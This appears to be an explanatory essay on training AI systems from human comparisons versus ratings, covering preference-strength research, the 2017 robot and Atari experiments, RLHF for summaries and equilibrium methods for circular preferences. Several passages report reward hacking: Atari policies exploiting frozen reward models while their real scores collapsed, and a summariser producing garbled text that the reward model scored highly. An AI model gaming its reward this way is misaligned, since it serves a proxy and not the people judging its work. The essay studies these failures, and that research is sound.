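The multiplier K does not depend on the number of items or judgements, so doubling the number of judgements halves both errors. If comparing is better with a thousand judgements, it is also better with a million, as long as there are enough judgements for the theorem to apply. The choice between the two methods depends only on how noisy each kind of judgement is and how widely the items differ in quality.

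The theorem gives only very loose bounds on K, from 0.0008 × κ to 5 / κ². Here κ is the chance that a judge gets a pair with the largest possible gap in quality right, multiplied by the chance of getting it wrong. If judges get such a pair right 98% of the time, κ is about 0.02, and K could be anything from 0.000016 to 13,000. In that case the theorem guarantees that comparing is better only if the random error in a score is more than a hundred times the random error in a comparison. The 2015 paper states the same decision rule and leaves the exact boundary to future work.

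The theorem supports running a small trial of both methods, but it can't replace the trial. It also covers only random error, not mistakes that most judges share.

The 2015 paper also reports different figures for some of the experiments. The error rate for people who typed in distances between cities is 20%, down from 46% in the 2014 version and close to the 17% for people who compared distances. For advertising taglines, scoring now has slightly less disagreement than comparing, at 42% against 44%. Comparing still has the lower error on the other six tasks, and the pooled results are the same in both versions, but the evidence that comparing is much more accurate is weaker than it appeared in the 2014 version.

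### Using both

Researchers can combine comparisons with ratings, and *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns from both. The model treats a rating as a comparison between the rated item and an imaginary one at the border between good and bad. It also estimates the position of that border from the data.

They tested it on simulated judges and 100 items with known scores. At first, comparisons alone, ratings alone and an even mix recovered the scores about equally well, with comparisons alone slightly ahead.

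Mixing ratings and comparisons worked better when the researchers changed the task to resemble a recommendation system, where getting the best items in the right order matters most. Each comparison used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating, so they used ratings to pick out promising items and comparisons to put those in order. In the most favourable case, the correlation with the true scores, weighted towards the best items, rose from about 0.6 with either method alone to over 0.9 with both. How they divided the budget made little difference, provided that each method got at least a tenth.

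That case had a budget large enough for 1,000 ratings of every item, and the simulated judges could rate the same item repeatedly with fresh random errors, whereas real people would remember their first answer. The simulation gives a good reason to try a quick round of ratings before a careful round of comparisons, but the size of the gain may be very different with real judges.

### What a comparison leaves out

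The imaginary border item marks the point where items become good enough, which comparisons alone don't show. If two answers both recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, one still wins, and the record of that win looks the same as a win between two excellent answers. A rating can show that both are unacceptable. A comparison with a fixed reference, such as a reply in which the system declines to answer, can also show this, because any answer that loses to that reply is worse than no answer.

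Comparisons also leave out preference strength, or how much better the winner is. The Bradley-Terry gap is not a reliable measure of strength because it depends on how consistently judges choose the winner, and a difference can be easy to see without being important. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two pairs of answers. The first pair differs only in that one answer has an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Judges would choose the better answer in each pair nearly 100% of the time, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally large.

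This matters because training often involves trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum give an example with two language models and three prompts. Model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, while Model B is slightly better on the other two, in ways such as spelling and style. If the medical correction is worth 100 and the smaller gains are worth 0.2 each, Model A is far better overall. But Model B wins two of the three comparisons, and an algorithm that is given only the wins can't determine that Model B's one loss matters more.

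Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can solve this problem from comparisons alone. They consider two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on a different one. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt but disagree on which prompt matters more, so they should get different models. Since the developers agree on every comparison, they would provide identical data, and any algorithm would have to choose the same model for both, which would be wrong for one of them. More comparisons don't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

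### Putting a price on the difference

Their remedy is to ask judges how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Economists often use this measure, called willingness to pay, for things that have no market price. Whitfill and Slocum prefer money to a five-point scale because five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, while a rating of 5 doesn't necessarily mean five times as much as a 1.

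The researchers hired five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, and collected more than 25,000 of these judgements on pairs of chatbot answers. For each pair, the judges ranked the answers and typed the most they would be happy to spend to get the better one, though they did not actually pay. For some of the data, the judges valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1, instead of in money. The researchers then rescaled each judge's amounts so that a judge who habitually typed large numbers would not count for more than the others.

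In one pair with a high value (6.34), the prompt asked for common data structures in computing. One answer listed several, and the other was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low value (0.13), both answers correctly explained the term "nuclear family", and one was a little more formal and informative. The judges said that giving an amount took roughly 6 to 10% longer than only choosing, although Whitfill and Slocum call this anecdotal. Judges agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of pairs that several of them saw.

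These judgements are still comparisons, because the judge puts a price on moving from one answer to the other and never scores an answer by itself. The amounts therefore show how strongly the judge prefers one answer to the other, but not whether either is acceptable.

To test whether the amounts contained real information, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the amounts and another only on which answer won, then used both to predict the amounts for new pairs. The model trained on amounts had a 56% lower average squared error, but the test favoured it because its training minimised the same kind of error. Some of the gain may come from learning the typical size of the amounts rather than which differences matter most.

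### Training on the amounts

Whitfill and Slocum ran three training experiments, each comparing direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, with a version that uses the amounts.

In the first experiment, the two models differed on only three prompts, so that judges could say which model they preferred overall. Judges gave amounts for each prompt and then chose between the models, and the researchers checked whether each training method would have favored the model the judge chose. The method with amounts did so in 90% of 401 cases, and the method with comparisons alone did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the method with amounts favored the judge's choice 92% of the time, against 33% for comparisons alone.

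The second experiment used a reward model in place of human judges. A language model trained on the exact differences in reward ended up with about 50% more reward than one trained only on which response won. It also had a higher reward after 2,000 training steps than the other had after 14,000. But the simulated judge's differences contained no errors, which no person could match, so this result is closer to an upper limit on the benefit.

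For the third experiment they trained a language model on the real judgements. The table gives the results.

| Measure | Trained on wins only | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the answer that the judge preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, with pairs weighted by the judge's amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, with pairs weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differed mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
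| Pairs that differed mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the importance of each difference and sorted the pairs into substance and style. The model trained on amounts did better on pairs with more important differences and clearly worse on style pairs, as expected if it had given up style to gain substance. But the gains are small, and most of the figures are close to 50%. They also depend heavily on the training settings. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model, the figures in the first row became 50% and 65%, and with a stronger penalty both fell to 34%.

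The first experiment is the best evidence that the amounts help, because it checked the result against people's actual preferences between models. But it involved only three prompts at a time, and nobody has an equally direct test for a model that answers millions of prompts.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that comparisons can't always identify the best model, but not how often they fail. In that first experiment, comparisons alone were enough in 83% of cases. A model that is better on the important prompts is often better on most of the others too.

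The theorem also depends on developers having to choose between improvements. If they can train a model that both corrects the medical error and improves the style, comparisons are enough to show that it beats both original models. To show that trade-offs are common, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test pairs while they trained a model on comparisons. By the end, the model's fit to the judges' choices had improved overall but was worse than at the start on 27% of the pairs. Some of this decline may reflect real trade-offs, but some could be ordinary error in learning from limited data, which knowing the preference strengths would not remove.

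The proof doesn't account for what a developer knows apart from the comparisons. A developer who already believes that medical errors matter most can give medical prompts more weight in training, without asking judges how much better one response is than another. This works for broad categories, but it won't separate a serious medical error from a trivial one.

Real comparisons may also contain more information about strength than the theorem allows for, because real judges are inconsistent. If judges often disagree about style but rarely about medical errors, the Bradley-Terry model will give the medical corrections larger gaps. Whitfill and Slocum object that most datasets contain only one verdict for each pair, so they don't show how often judges would disagree. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain in *ResponseRank* that a reward model therefore has to learn strength by generalising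 between comparisons. It can pool what it learns from many medical answers, even if judges saw each pair only once. But this does not help with the spelling mistake and the dangerous advice, because judges nearly always agree on both.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley-Terry model because they cluster more tightly around the middle than its curve does. This objection is weaker, because the model describes how verdicts on one pair vary and doesn't predict how many pairs in a dataset will be close or lopsided.

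There are easier ways to learn how strong a preference is than asking for a price. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* describes a method that keeps ties and verdicts such as "slightly better", which standard training discards, and includes a proof that the finer detail helps. Kaufmann and colleagues use the time a judge takes, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. Some judges are slower than others, so the method ranks response times only within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one judge. In simulations, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as the Bradley-Terry model to do equally well. With real judges, a quick choice may also mean that the answers were short or that the judge did not read them.

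The strength of preferences also matters when judges want different things. If A has a win share of 75%, every judge could slightly prefer A and sometimes pick B by mistake. It could also be that three-quarters of the judges slightly prefer A while the rest strongly prefer B, in which case B might be better on average. Thurstone saw that pooling different people's verdicts is safe only if the group is not "split in some curious way". According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a policy trained on Bradley-Terry rewards, with no penalty for moving away from its starting point, will always give the answer with the highest average win share, however strong or weak the preferences behind it.

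Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad this can get. They divided the average benefit to users from the best possible policy by the average benefit from the policy that training produces. In the worst case for standard RLHF, this ratio grows exponentially as each user's choices become more consistent, and for some ways of choosing the pairs it has no limit. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, analysed a version of RLHF that limits how large the rewards can get. They reached a more favourable verdict, calling RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in their subtitle, meaning that it does reasonably well at maximising average benefit.

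## The argument for directing AI systems by comparison, and its first large tests

The case for directing AI systems by comparison rests on four premises:

1. For many goals, nobody can write a reward formula.
2. People can recognise better behaviour even when they cannot specify it or demonstrate it.
3. People compare more consistently than they score.
4. A model can generalise from a small number of verdicts to behaviour that no judge has seen.

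If all four claims are true, developers can afford to train a system towards a goal that nobody can define. But only the claim about consistency is a reason to prefer comparisons to scores. If it is false, developers could follow the same procedure but ask judges for scores out of ten.

The claim about formulas is a matter of degree. OpenAI's researchers did write a formula for a backflip, but it produced a worse backflip than comparisons did. A formula can also measure things that a judge can't see. The standard formulas for simulated robots deduct points for moving the joints with too much force, and Christiano and colleagues removed this deduction from their experiments because force doesn't show up in a video clip.

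### Evaluating and producing

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) generalized the claim about recognition in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour, where "easier" could mean less work or fewer insights. If so, people can train systems to do things that people can't do themselves. Demonstrations are more limited, because the demonstrator has to know how to do the task well, and a system that copies the demonstrator rarely becomes much better at it.

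They support the assumption with an analogy from computer science. Suppose someone has a map and wants a round trip that visits every town exactly once. The known methods can take exponentially long to find one in the worst case, but anyone can check a proposed route quickly by following it. Most computer scientists believe that many problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly.

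The analogy works best for tasks that need no judge, since a computer can check the route. Another of their examples is a research paper, which is hard to write but "often much easier" to assess, as peer reviewers routinely do. Reviewers have no mechanical check, however, and can miss errors. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike still argued that academic research, including research on how to align AI systems, is easier to evaluate than to produce.

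Leike and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions. The answer is only one word, but a judge may have to work it out independently to evaluate it. They argue that also asking for an explanation makes evaluation easier again, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to write. This is true only if the judge knows enough to find the flaw in a bad explanation. The car owner with two diagnoses had an explanation from each garage and still couldn't tell which was right.

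They also list work that people may be unable to evaluate directly, such as machine code, a company's computer network, or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects take time to appear. They conclude that unaided people cannot use a reward model to train systems for such tasks. The assumption therefore applies to many tasks but not all.

In theory, comparisons can also leave less doubt than demonstrations about what a person wants. A demonstration shows only that one course of action is at least as good as the others from the same starting point, whereas a comparison can rank any two courses of action, including two bad ones. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) includes a proof of this advantage.

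But the proof concerns only what comparisons could reveal in total, and people convey information slowly. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimated that a person can convey only a few hundred bits an hour, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In their experiments with video games, adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance.

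### Christiano's reasons for comparing

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, explained his preference for comparisons in *Optimizing with comparisons*, an early note on the website Arbital. He imagined having to rate a system's actions himself and found that this "feels really hard".

One reason was that a fair rating depends on what the system could have done instead. A clumsy but accurate paragraph might deserve a high mark if the system's other attempts were gibberish, and a low mark if it could easily have written a better one. A judge rating a single paragraph has to guess how capable the system is, which isn't necessary when choosing the better of two.

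The other reason was that scores have to be both sensitive and consistent. Suppose a system finds a way to improve its answers by a twentieth of a mark out of ten. If the judge gives only whole marks, both versions get a 6 and the system isn't rewarded for the improvement. Finer marks let the system learn from the difference, but only if the judge's standard stays steady. A judge who becomes stricter by a tenth of a mark during the day will give the improved answer a lower mark than the original got earlier. Even if the judge is right on average, random errors in the marks add noise that a direct comparison could avoid.

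Christiano considered two other ways around the problem. An evaluator with unlimited time could work out everything the system was capable of and rate each action accordingly, but no real evaluator has that much time. Alternatively, a critic could propose a better action, and the judge could lower the rating if the proposal was good. Christiano thought that comparing two outputs of the same system was a simpler version of using a critic. He also asked what training would settle on if the verdicts were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. He considered human feedback the most important use for comparisons, especially early in training, when every output is bad and would get a similar score.

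These reasons come from introspection, but an experiment supports the one about expectations. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, the trainer rated the dog on a slider from -50 (punishment) to 50 (praise and treats).

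The researchers had scripted the dog's moves. In the first two rounds, some trainers saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw one that took an unnecessary detour around them, and some saw one that took the best route. In the third round every dog took the detour. Trainers who had seen the bad dog praised the first step of the detour, giving it 9.8 on average. Trainers in the other two groups punished the same step, with an average of -18.3 among those who had already seen the detour and -10.8 among those who had seen the best route.

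These trainers were trying to teach, so some may have praised the detour as encouragement, not because they thought it was good. MacGlashan and colleagues consider this a sensible teaching strategy and designed an algorithm that takes advantage of it. But an algorithm that treated the scores as a measure of quality would wrongly learn that the detour was good. The researchers did not ask for comparisons, so the experiment shows a problem with scores but not that comparisons solve it.

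Inconsistent ratings can still be useful. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a small study in which eight people often gave different ratings to runs that had earned about the same reward. Training on their ratings worked only slightly worse than training on simulated ratings without human error.

### The 2017 experiments, step by step

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari video games. These tasks already have reward formulas. The researchers hid the rewards from the system and used them to measure how much it had learned.

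Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the method. They got a short description of each task, and before judging a game they had to play it for five minutes. They were instructed to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the system got into its situation. For several of the robots, the main criterion was movement to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. Judges usually took three to five seconds to pick a clip, call a tie or say that they couldn't tell.

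The researchers used clips of one to two seconds, roughly the length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to the clip. With very short clips, judges spent most of their time working out what was going on. Longer clips took longer to judge but gave more information per verdict. The researchers also tried single frames on the robot tasks, but they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results.

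The reward model gives a number to every moment in a clip and adds them up. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns the gap between the two totals into a probability that the judge will prefer each clip. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicted the verdict:

loss = −ln(probability that the model gave to the judge's choice)

Suppose the first clip totals 3 and the second totals 2. The formula gives the first clip a 73% chance of being picked. The loss is 0.31 if the judge picks the first clip and 1.31 if the judge picks the second, in which case training narrows the gap between the totals or reverses their order. If the judge calls a tie, the loss is lowest when the totals are equal. The judge never says which moment in a clip was good, so the reward model has to infer this from many clips that share some moments and differ in others.

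A tired judge may press the wrong button even when one clip is obviously better. If the totals differ by 10, the formula gives the worse clip a chance of about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake would produce a loss of 10 and could distort the reward model. The researchers therefore assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time. Even a much worse clip then has about a 5% chance of winning, which limits the loss from a mistake to about 3.

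The researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the verdicts, drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, and selected those on which the models disagreed most. Ibarz and colleagues later found no benefit from choosing pairs this way in Atari games and went back to random pairs.

The judging continued throughout training, though at a falling rate. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from the start, when the policy was still moving at random. Collecting all the comparisons at the start gave poor results. In the table tennis game Pong, the reward model sometimes learned only part of the goal, so the system learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

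### What 700 and 5,500 comparisons achieved

The table shows how many human comparisons each experiment used.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight robotics tasks | 700 each | Mostly close to training on the real reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Mixed, from better than the real reward to failure on the first level |
| Backflip | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
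| Running on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | about 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the time |

These results are good evidence that a reward model can generalise from few comparisons. Judging a game took about five hours, which the researchers estimated would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. They argued that reducing the number of comparisons much further would bring little benefit.

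The evidence has some gaps. The researchers ran each of the eight robotics tasks only once with human judges, and one researcher was the judge for two of the tasks. They also judged the backflip and the other two new behaviours themselves. These three had no reward formula to measure success, so readers have to assess them from the videos.

The researchers also used a program as the judge, which always picked the clip with the higher real reward. On the robotics tasks, human verdicts usually ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. They were clearly better on one task, where the instructions told judges to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, and this helped it learn. In the racing game Enduro, human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, while the game gave points only for overtaking. The system learned more from the judges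 than from the game's points.

With 1,400 of the program's comparisons, training on the robotics tasks did slightly better than training on the real reward. A conference reviewer of Christiano and colleagues' paper found this suspicious, since the comparisons contained less information than the rewards behind them. The researchers attributed the result to the reward model learning to reward behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward, which gives the policy earlier hints, but the reviewer was not satisfied. Another reviewer suggested that people judge how promising a situation is, not just what has been earned so far, which would have a similar effect.

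The method fell short in other games. On Space Invaders and Breakout, the system improved substantially but never matched training on the real reward, even when the program judged the clips. On Qbert, the system learned from the program's judgments but failed to get past the first level with human ones. The researchers suspected that short clips of the game were confusing and hard to evaluate. If so, Qbert is a counterexample to the claim that people can recognise better behaviour, at least from clips of less than two seconds.

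### Did the experiments show that comparing beats scoring?

Christiano and colleagues say they used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They report this as their experience, without measurements, and their paper doesn't include an experiment in which people scored clips.

They did test the two formats with the program as judge. In one version the program compared two clips, and in the other it gave the exact total reward for a clip, which the reward model learned to predict. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks. The researchers thought this was because reward sizes varied so much that exact totals were hard to predict. In the Atari games they had already reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, which removed this difficulty. The two formats performed differently on individual games, but neither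 was consistently better.

The program makes no mistakes in either format, so this test isn't evidence about human consistency. It also doesn't show that scores contain less useful information than comparisons. Exact totals can be sorted into a ranking, so scores must have done poorly on the robotics tasks because of how the reward model learned from them. Comparisons conveniently avoided a scaling problem that a different training method might also solve.

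Later researchers often repeated the claim about people without testing it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) says comparisons are widely used because researchers assume they are easier to give than scores. But some have measured consistency, with mixed results.

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) asked university students to judge 800 machine translations from German to English. Sixteen students rated each translation from 1 to 5, and another 14 compared the same translations in pairs. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

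| | Ratings | Ratings, adjusted | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between students | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Agreement of students with themselves | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The adjusted ratings correct for each student's marking habits, as with the exam essays. Students who compared were more consistent when they judged the same items again, but with so few students the difference could be due to chance. Students who compared agreed with each other no more than students who rated did. The researchers had picked pairs that an automatic measure scored far apart in quality, which should have made comparing easier. A reward model trained on the adjusted ratings predicted translation quality better than one trained on comparisons.

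In a newer study, experts agreed more when they compared items than when they rated them. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and brushwork. Each expert both rated and compared the same paintings, so differences between people or paintings could not explain the result. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for ratings. The advantage tended to be larger for more subjective qualities.

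Each expert compared each painting about 24 times but rated it only once, which could explain the advantage of comparisons. Zhao and colleagues report that this advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements. A five-point scale also forces many ties among 50 paintings, so ratings on a finer scale might have done better.

The results for circles, city distances and paintings suggest that people often compare more consistently than they score. The results for translations and exam essays show that this isn't always so, and that adjusting for each judge's habits can make scores just as good as comparisons. None of these tests used short clips of robots, so nobody has tested the claim in the setting where Christiano and colleagues made it.

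### When judges try to help

Ibarz and colleagues extended the 2017 experiments to nine Atari games and up to 6,800 comparisons per game. Their results were less favourable to human judges. In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained on people's judgments played clearly worse than agents trained on the program's.

This happened partly because the judges tried to help by preferring clips in which the system seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, much as the judges of Enduro had rewarded progress towards overtaking. But here the reward model learned to reward the direction itself, and the system got stuck repeating the same fruitless moves. People can recognise that a clip looks promising and still be wrong about what the system will learn from their choice.

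In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges' preferences also differed from the game's score. The judges marked the system down for dying, which the score does not penalize. A system that learned to avoid dying would score worse even if it was doing what the judges wanted.

Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where a player has to do many things right before earning any points. A judge can only choose between things the policy has already done, and a policy that moves at random in these games almost never does anything worth choosing. Human demonstrations helped by giving the policy useful behavior to start from. On Qbert, the system did better with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone.

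The researchers also took reward models from successful runs, froze them and used them to train new policies from scratch. In three games, the new policy found ways to earn a high predicted reward while its real score collapsed. They found no lasting problem like this when judges kept comparing clips during training, because judges could mark down the exploit as soon as the policy began to use it. This qualifies the claim that a reward model can generalise from a few verdicts, since a model that worked for the policy it was trained alongside did not always generalise well enough to train another one.

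### From robots to summaries

OpenAI researchers then applied the method to language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), judges picked the best of four pieces of text, so they compared more options for each prompt they read. On summarisation tasks, the judges liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, and they often disagreed with the researchers about which summaries were good.

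Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), tried to fix this by working more closely with their judges. They chose Reddit posts, mostly about relationships, that included a short summary by the poster. The goal was to write a summary of fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words) that would tell someone who hadn't read the post what it said.

According to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the researchers hired about 80 contractors as judges and paid them by the hour so that nobody would gain by rushing. They trained the judges on pairs of summaries that the researchers had already judged, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed those who did worst. Before seeing the post, a judge wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which helped expose ambiguous summaries. The judge then compared the two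 on a nine-point scale of confidence. The reward model learned only which summary the judge preferred.

Even with this preparation, judging was hard. The appendix to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes a post by someone who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without a mother and is having trouble with the bridal party. One summary covered both subjects but wrongly claimed that the writer was unsure about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only a fear of crying and offending the mother-in-law. Four judges chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one.

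On one set of pairs, judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the training data, judges agreed with each other 72% of the time. Taking the majority of three verdicts raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers usually collected only one verdict per pair so that they could cover more pairs. They also found that throwing out the less confident verdicts made the reward model worse, so having more comparisons was more useful than keeping only the better ones.

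### What the summaries showed

The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons and used them to train language models of two sizes. Judges preferred the smaller model's summaries to the Reddit users' own in 61% of cases. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43%. For the larger model trained on comparisons, it was about 70%.

Some of the improvement came from length. The judges tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to use nearly all the space they were allowed. Adjusting for length lowered the larger model's win rate from 70% to 65%.

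The models also wrote good summaries of news articles, although the comparisons used to train them were all of Reddit summaries. For this test the researchers used ratings from 1 to 7 instead of comparisons, because the models' summaries were about half as long as those of the systems trained on news. Comparing them directly would have been difficult, since a judge would have had to decide how much to mark down a shorter summary for leaving things out.

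The reward model generalised well in other ways. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model preferred the original 97% of the time. The reward model also agreed with judges more often than ROUGE, a standard formula that counts how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE agreed with judges about 57% of the time on summaries by the imitating models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries by the models trained on comparisons. The reward model agreed with them 62% of the time on those summaries. This supports the premise about formulas, since the best-known formula for the task stopped being informative once the summaries were good.

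The experiment did not test whether comparing summaries works better than scoring them. Stiennon and colleagues cite another group's work on dialogue to justify using comparisons. The experiment also did not show that comparisons are a better use of people's time than demonstrations. The judges spent thousands of hours on comparisons, while the imitating models learned from summaries that Reddit users had already written, many of them carelessly. A fair test would have required paying skilled writers for the same number of hours and training a model on their work, which the researchers say they could not afford.

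### Training too hard on the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimize a policy against the reward model. They trained several policies with the same reward model, varying the penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a strong penalty, the policy changed only a little, and judges preferred its summaries to the original model's. As the penalty weakened, the predicted reward kept rising, but judges began to like the summaries less. Eventually, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the judges' preferences.

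OpenAI gives an example of a summary written by such a policy. The original post is from a 28-year-old asking whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. The summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and later includes the phrase "shitty ass policy". People who had read the post could still recognise that this was worse than an ordinary summary. The reward model gave it a high score because it had been trained on a narrow range of mostly sensible summaries, and this one was unlike any of them.

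In the Atari games, judges could correct such errors because they compared new clips while the policy was learning. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, so no judge saw the garbled summaries until the policy had already learned to write them.

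## Training on wins and losses without a reward model

The garbled gymnastics summary got a high reward because the reward model misjudged it. Developers can leave out the reward model and reward each answer for the comparisons it wins. This also avoids the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that one score per answer can explain the verdicts. That assumption is false when preferences are circular, as when A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

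### Circular preferences

Suppose three equal groups of judges read summaries A, B and C. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each judge's ranking is consistent, but two-thirds of the judges prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

No set of scores fits these verdicts, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. A reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison would give all three summaries the same score. If the data were slightly uneven, one summary would get the highest score, and training would push the policy to write that one nearly every time, even though two-thirds of the judges would prefer one of the others to it.

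A single judge can also have circular preferences, favouring A over B, B over C, and C over A. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had language models compare three chatbots' answers to the same instruction. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were circular for about 4% of instructions when the chatbots clearly differed in ability, and for about 8% when all three were similar. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's were circular for 21 to 23% in both situations. Some circles arose because the judges favoured an answer for its position in the prompt. When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, they found no circles among 20 chatbots.

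Circles therefore seem uncommon with a capable judge, and most likely when the alternatives are close, so a wrong choice does little harm. They are a more serious problem when groups of judges want different things.

### The comparison as a game

Christiano's solution, proposed in a note on Arbital, is to treat the comparison as a game between two players. Each player submits an answer, and the winner gains a point while the loser loses one, so the game is zero-sum. Players can choose their answers at random, and the game is in equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing the probabilities with which they choose each answer.

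Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. A player who submits nothing but A will lose every round to an opponent who submits C. If the player instead submits A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, the average number of points per round is:

- against A: c − b
- against B: a − c
- against C: b − a

These three numbers add up to zero, so if one is positive, another must be negative, and the opponent can choose the answer that makes the player lose. The player can prevent this only by making all three zero, which means submitting each answer a third of the time. This game is rock, paper, scissors. With the three groups of judges, each win is worth a third as much on average, but the equilibrium is the same.

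If the verdicts do fit a single ranking, the equilibrium is to submit the top answer every time, as with ordinary rewards.

Christiano argues for the equilibrium on the grounds that nothing "reliably outperforms" any option in it. For any option in the equilibrium and any rival, the option does better than the rival against some opponent. For example, C beats A, but A beats B and C doesn't. A fourth summary that lost to all three would never appear in the equilibrium. Christiano thought the equilibrium was the only solution that could be sensible when preferences come as comparisons, but added that being the only candidate does not make it sensible.

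### From search engines to chatbots

A search engine can compare two ranking methods by mixing their results on one page and seeing which method's links people click. Finding the best option through such contests is called the dueling bandits problem. Most researchers had assumed that one option beats all the others. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) dropped this assumption in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* and looked for a mixture of options that wins at least half the time against any opponent. They called this mixture the von Neumann winner, and it is the same equilibrium that Christiano described.

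A von Neumann winner always exists. Both players have the same options and payoffs, so the game can't favour either. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees that each player has a mixture that at least breaks even.

A simpler rule is to pick the option that beats the most others, but duplicates can distort the result. In the circle, each option beats one other. If someone adds an exact copy of B, A beats two options and becomes the winner. In the equilibrium, the two copies of B share B's one-third probability. Handling duplicates this way is useful for language models, which can easily write several nearly identical answers to the same prompt.

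Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They train a preference model that takes two answers together and predicts how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer the first. This model can represent circular preferences. They then train the policy towards the equilibrium, known as a Nash equilibrium.

In one example, the preferences of three types of people form a cycle among three answers. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium policy gives two answers 35% of the time each and the third 30% of the time. A policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward gives only one answer. If the first type became slightly more common than the others, the Bradley-Terry policy would switch completely to a different answer, while the equilibrium would shift only a little.

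Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single policy can find the equilibrium by playing against itself. A second policy is unnecessary because two identical players in a symmetric game would learn the same things and stay identical. In a simulation with three groups of judges and circular preferences, their policy learned the equilibrium almost exactly, while a policy that used a reward model typically ended up choosing a single option.

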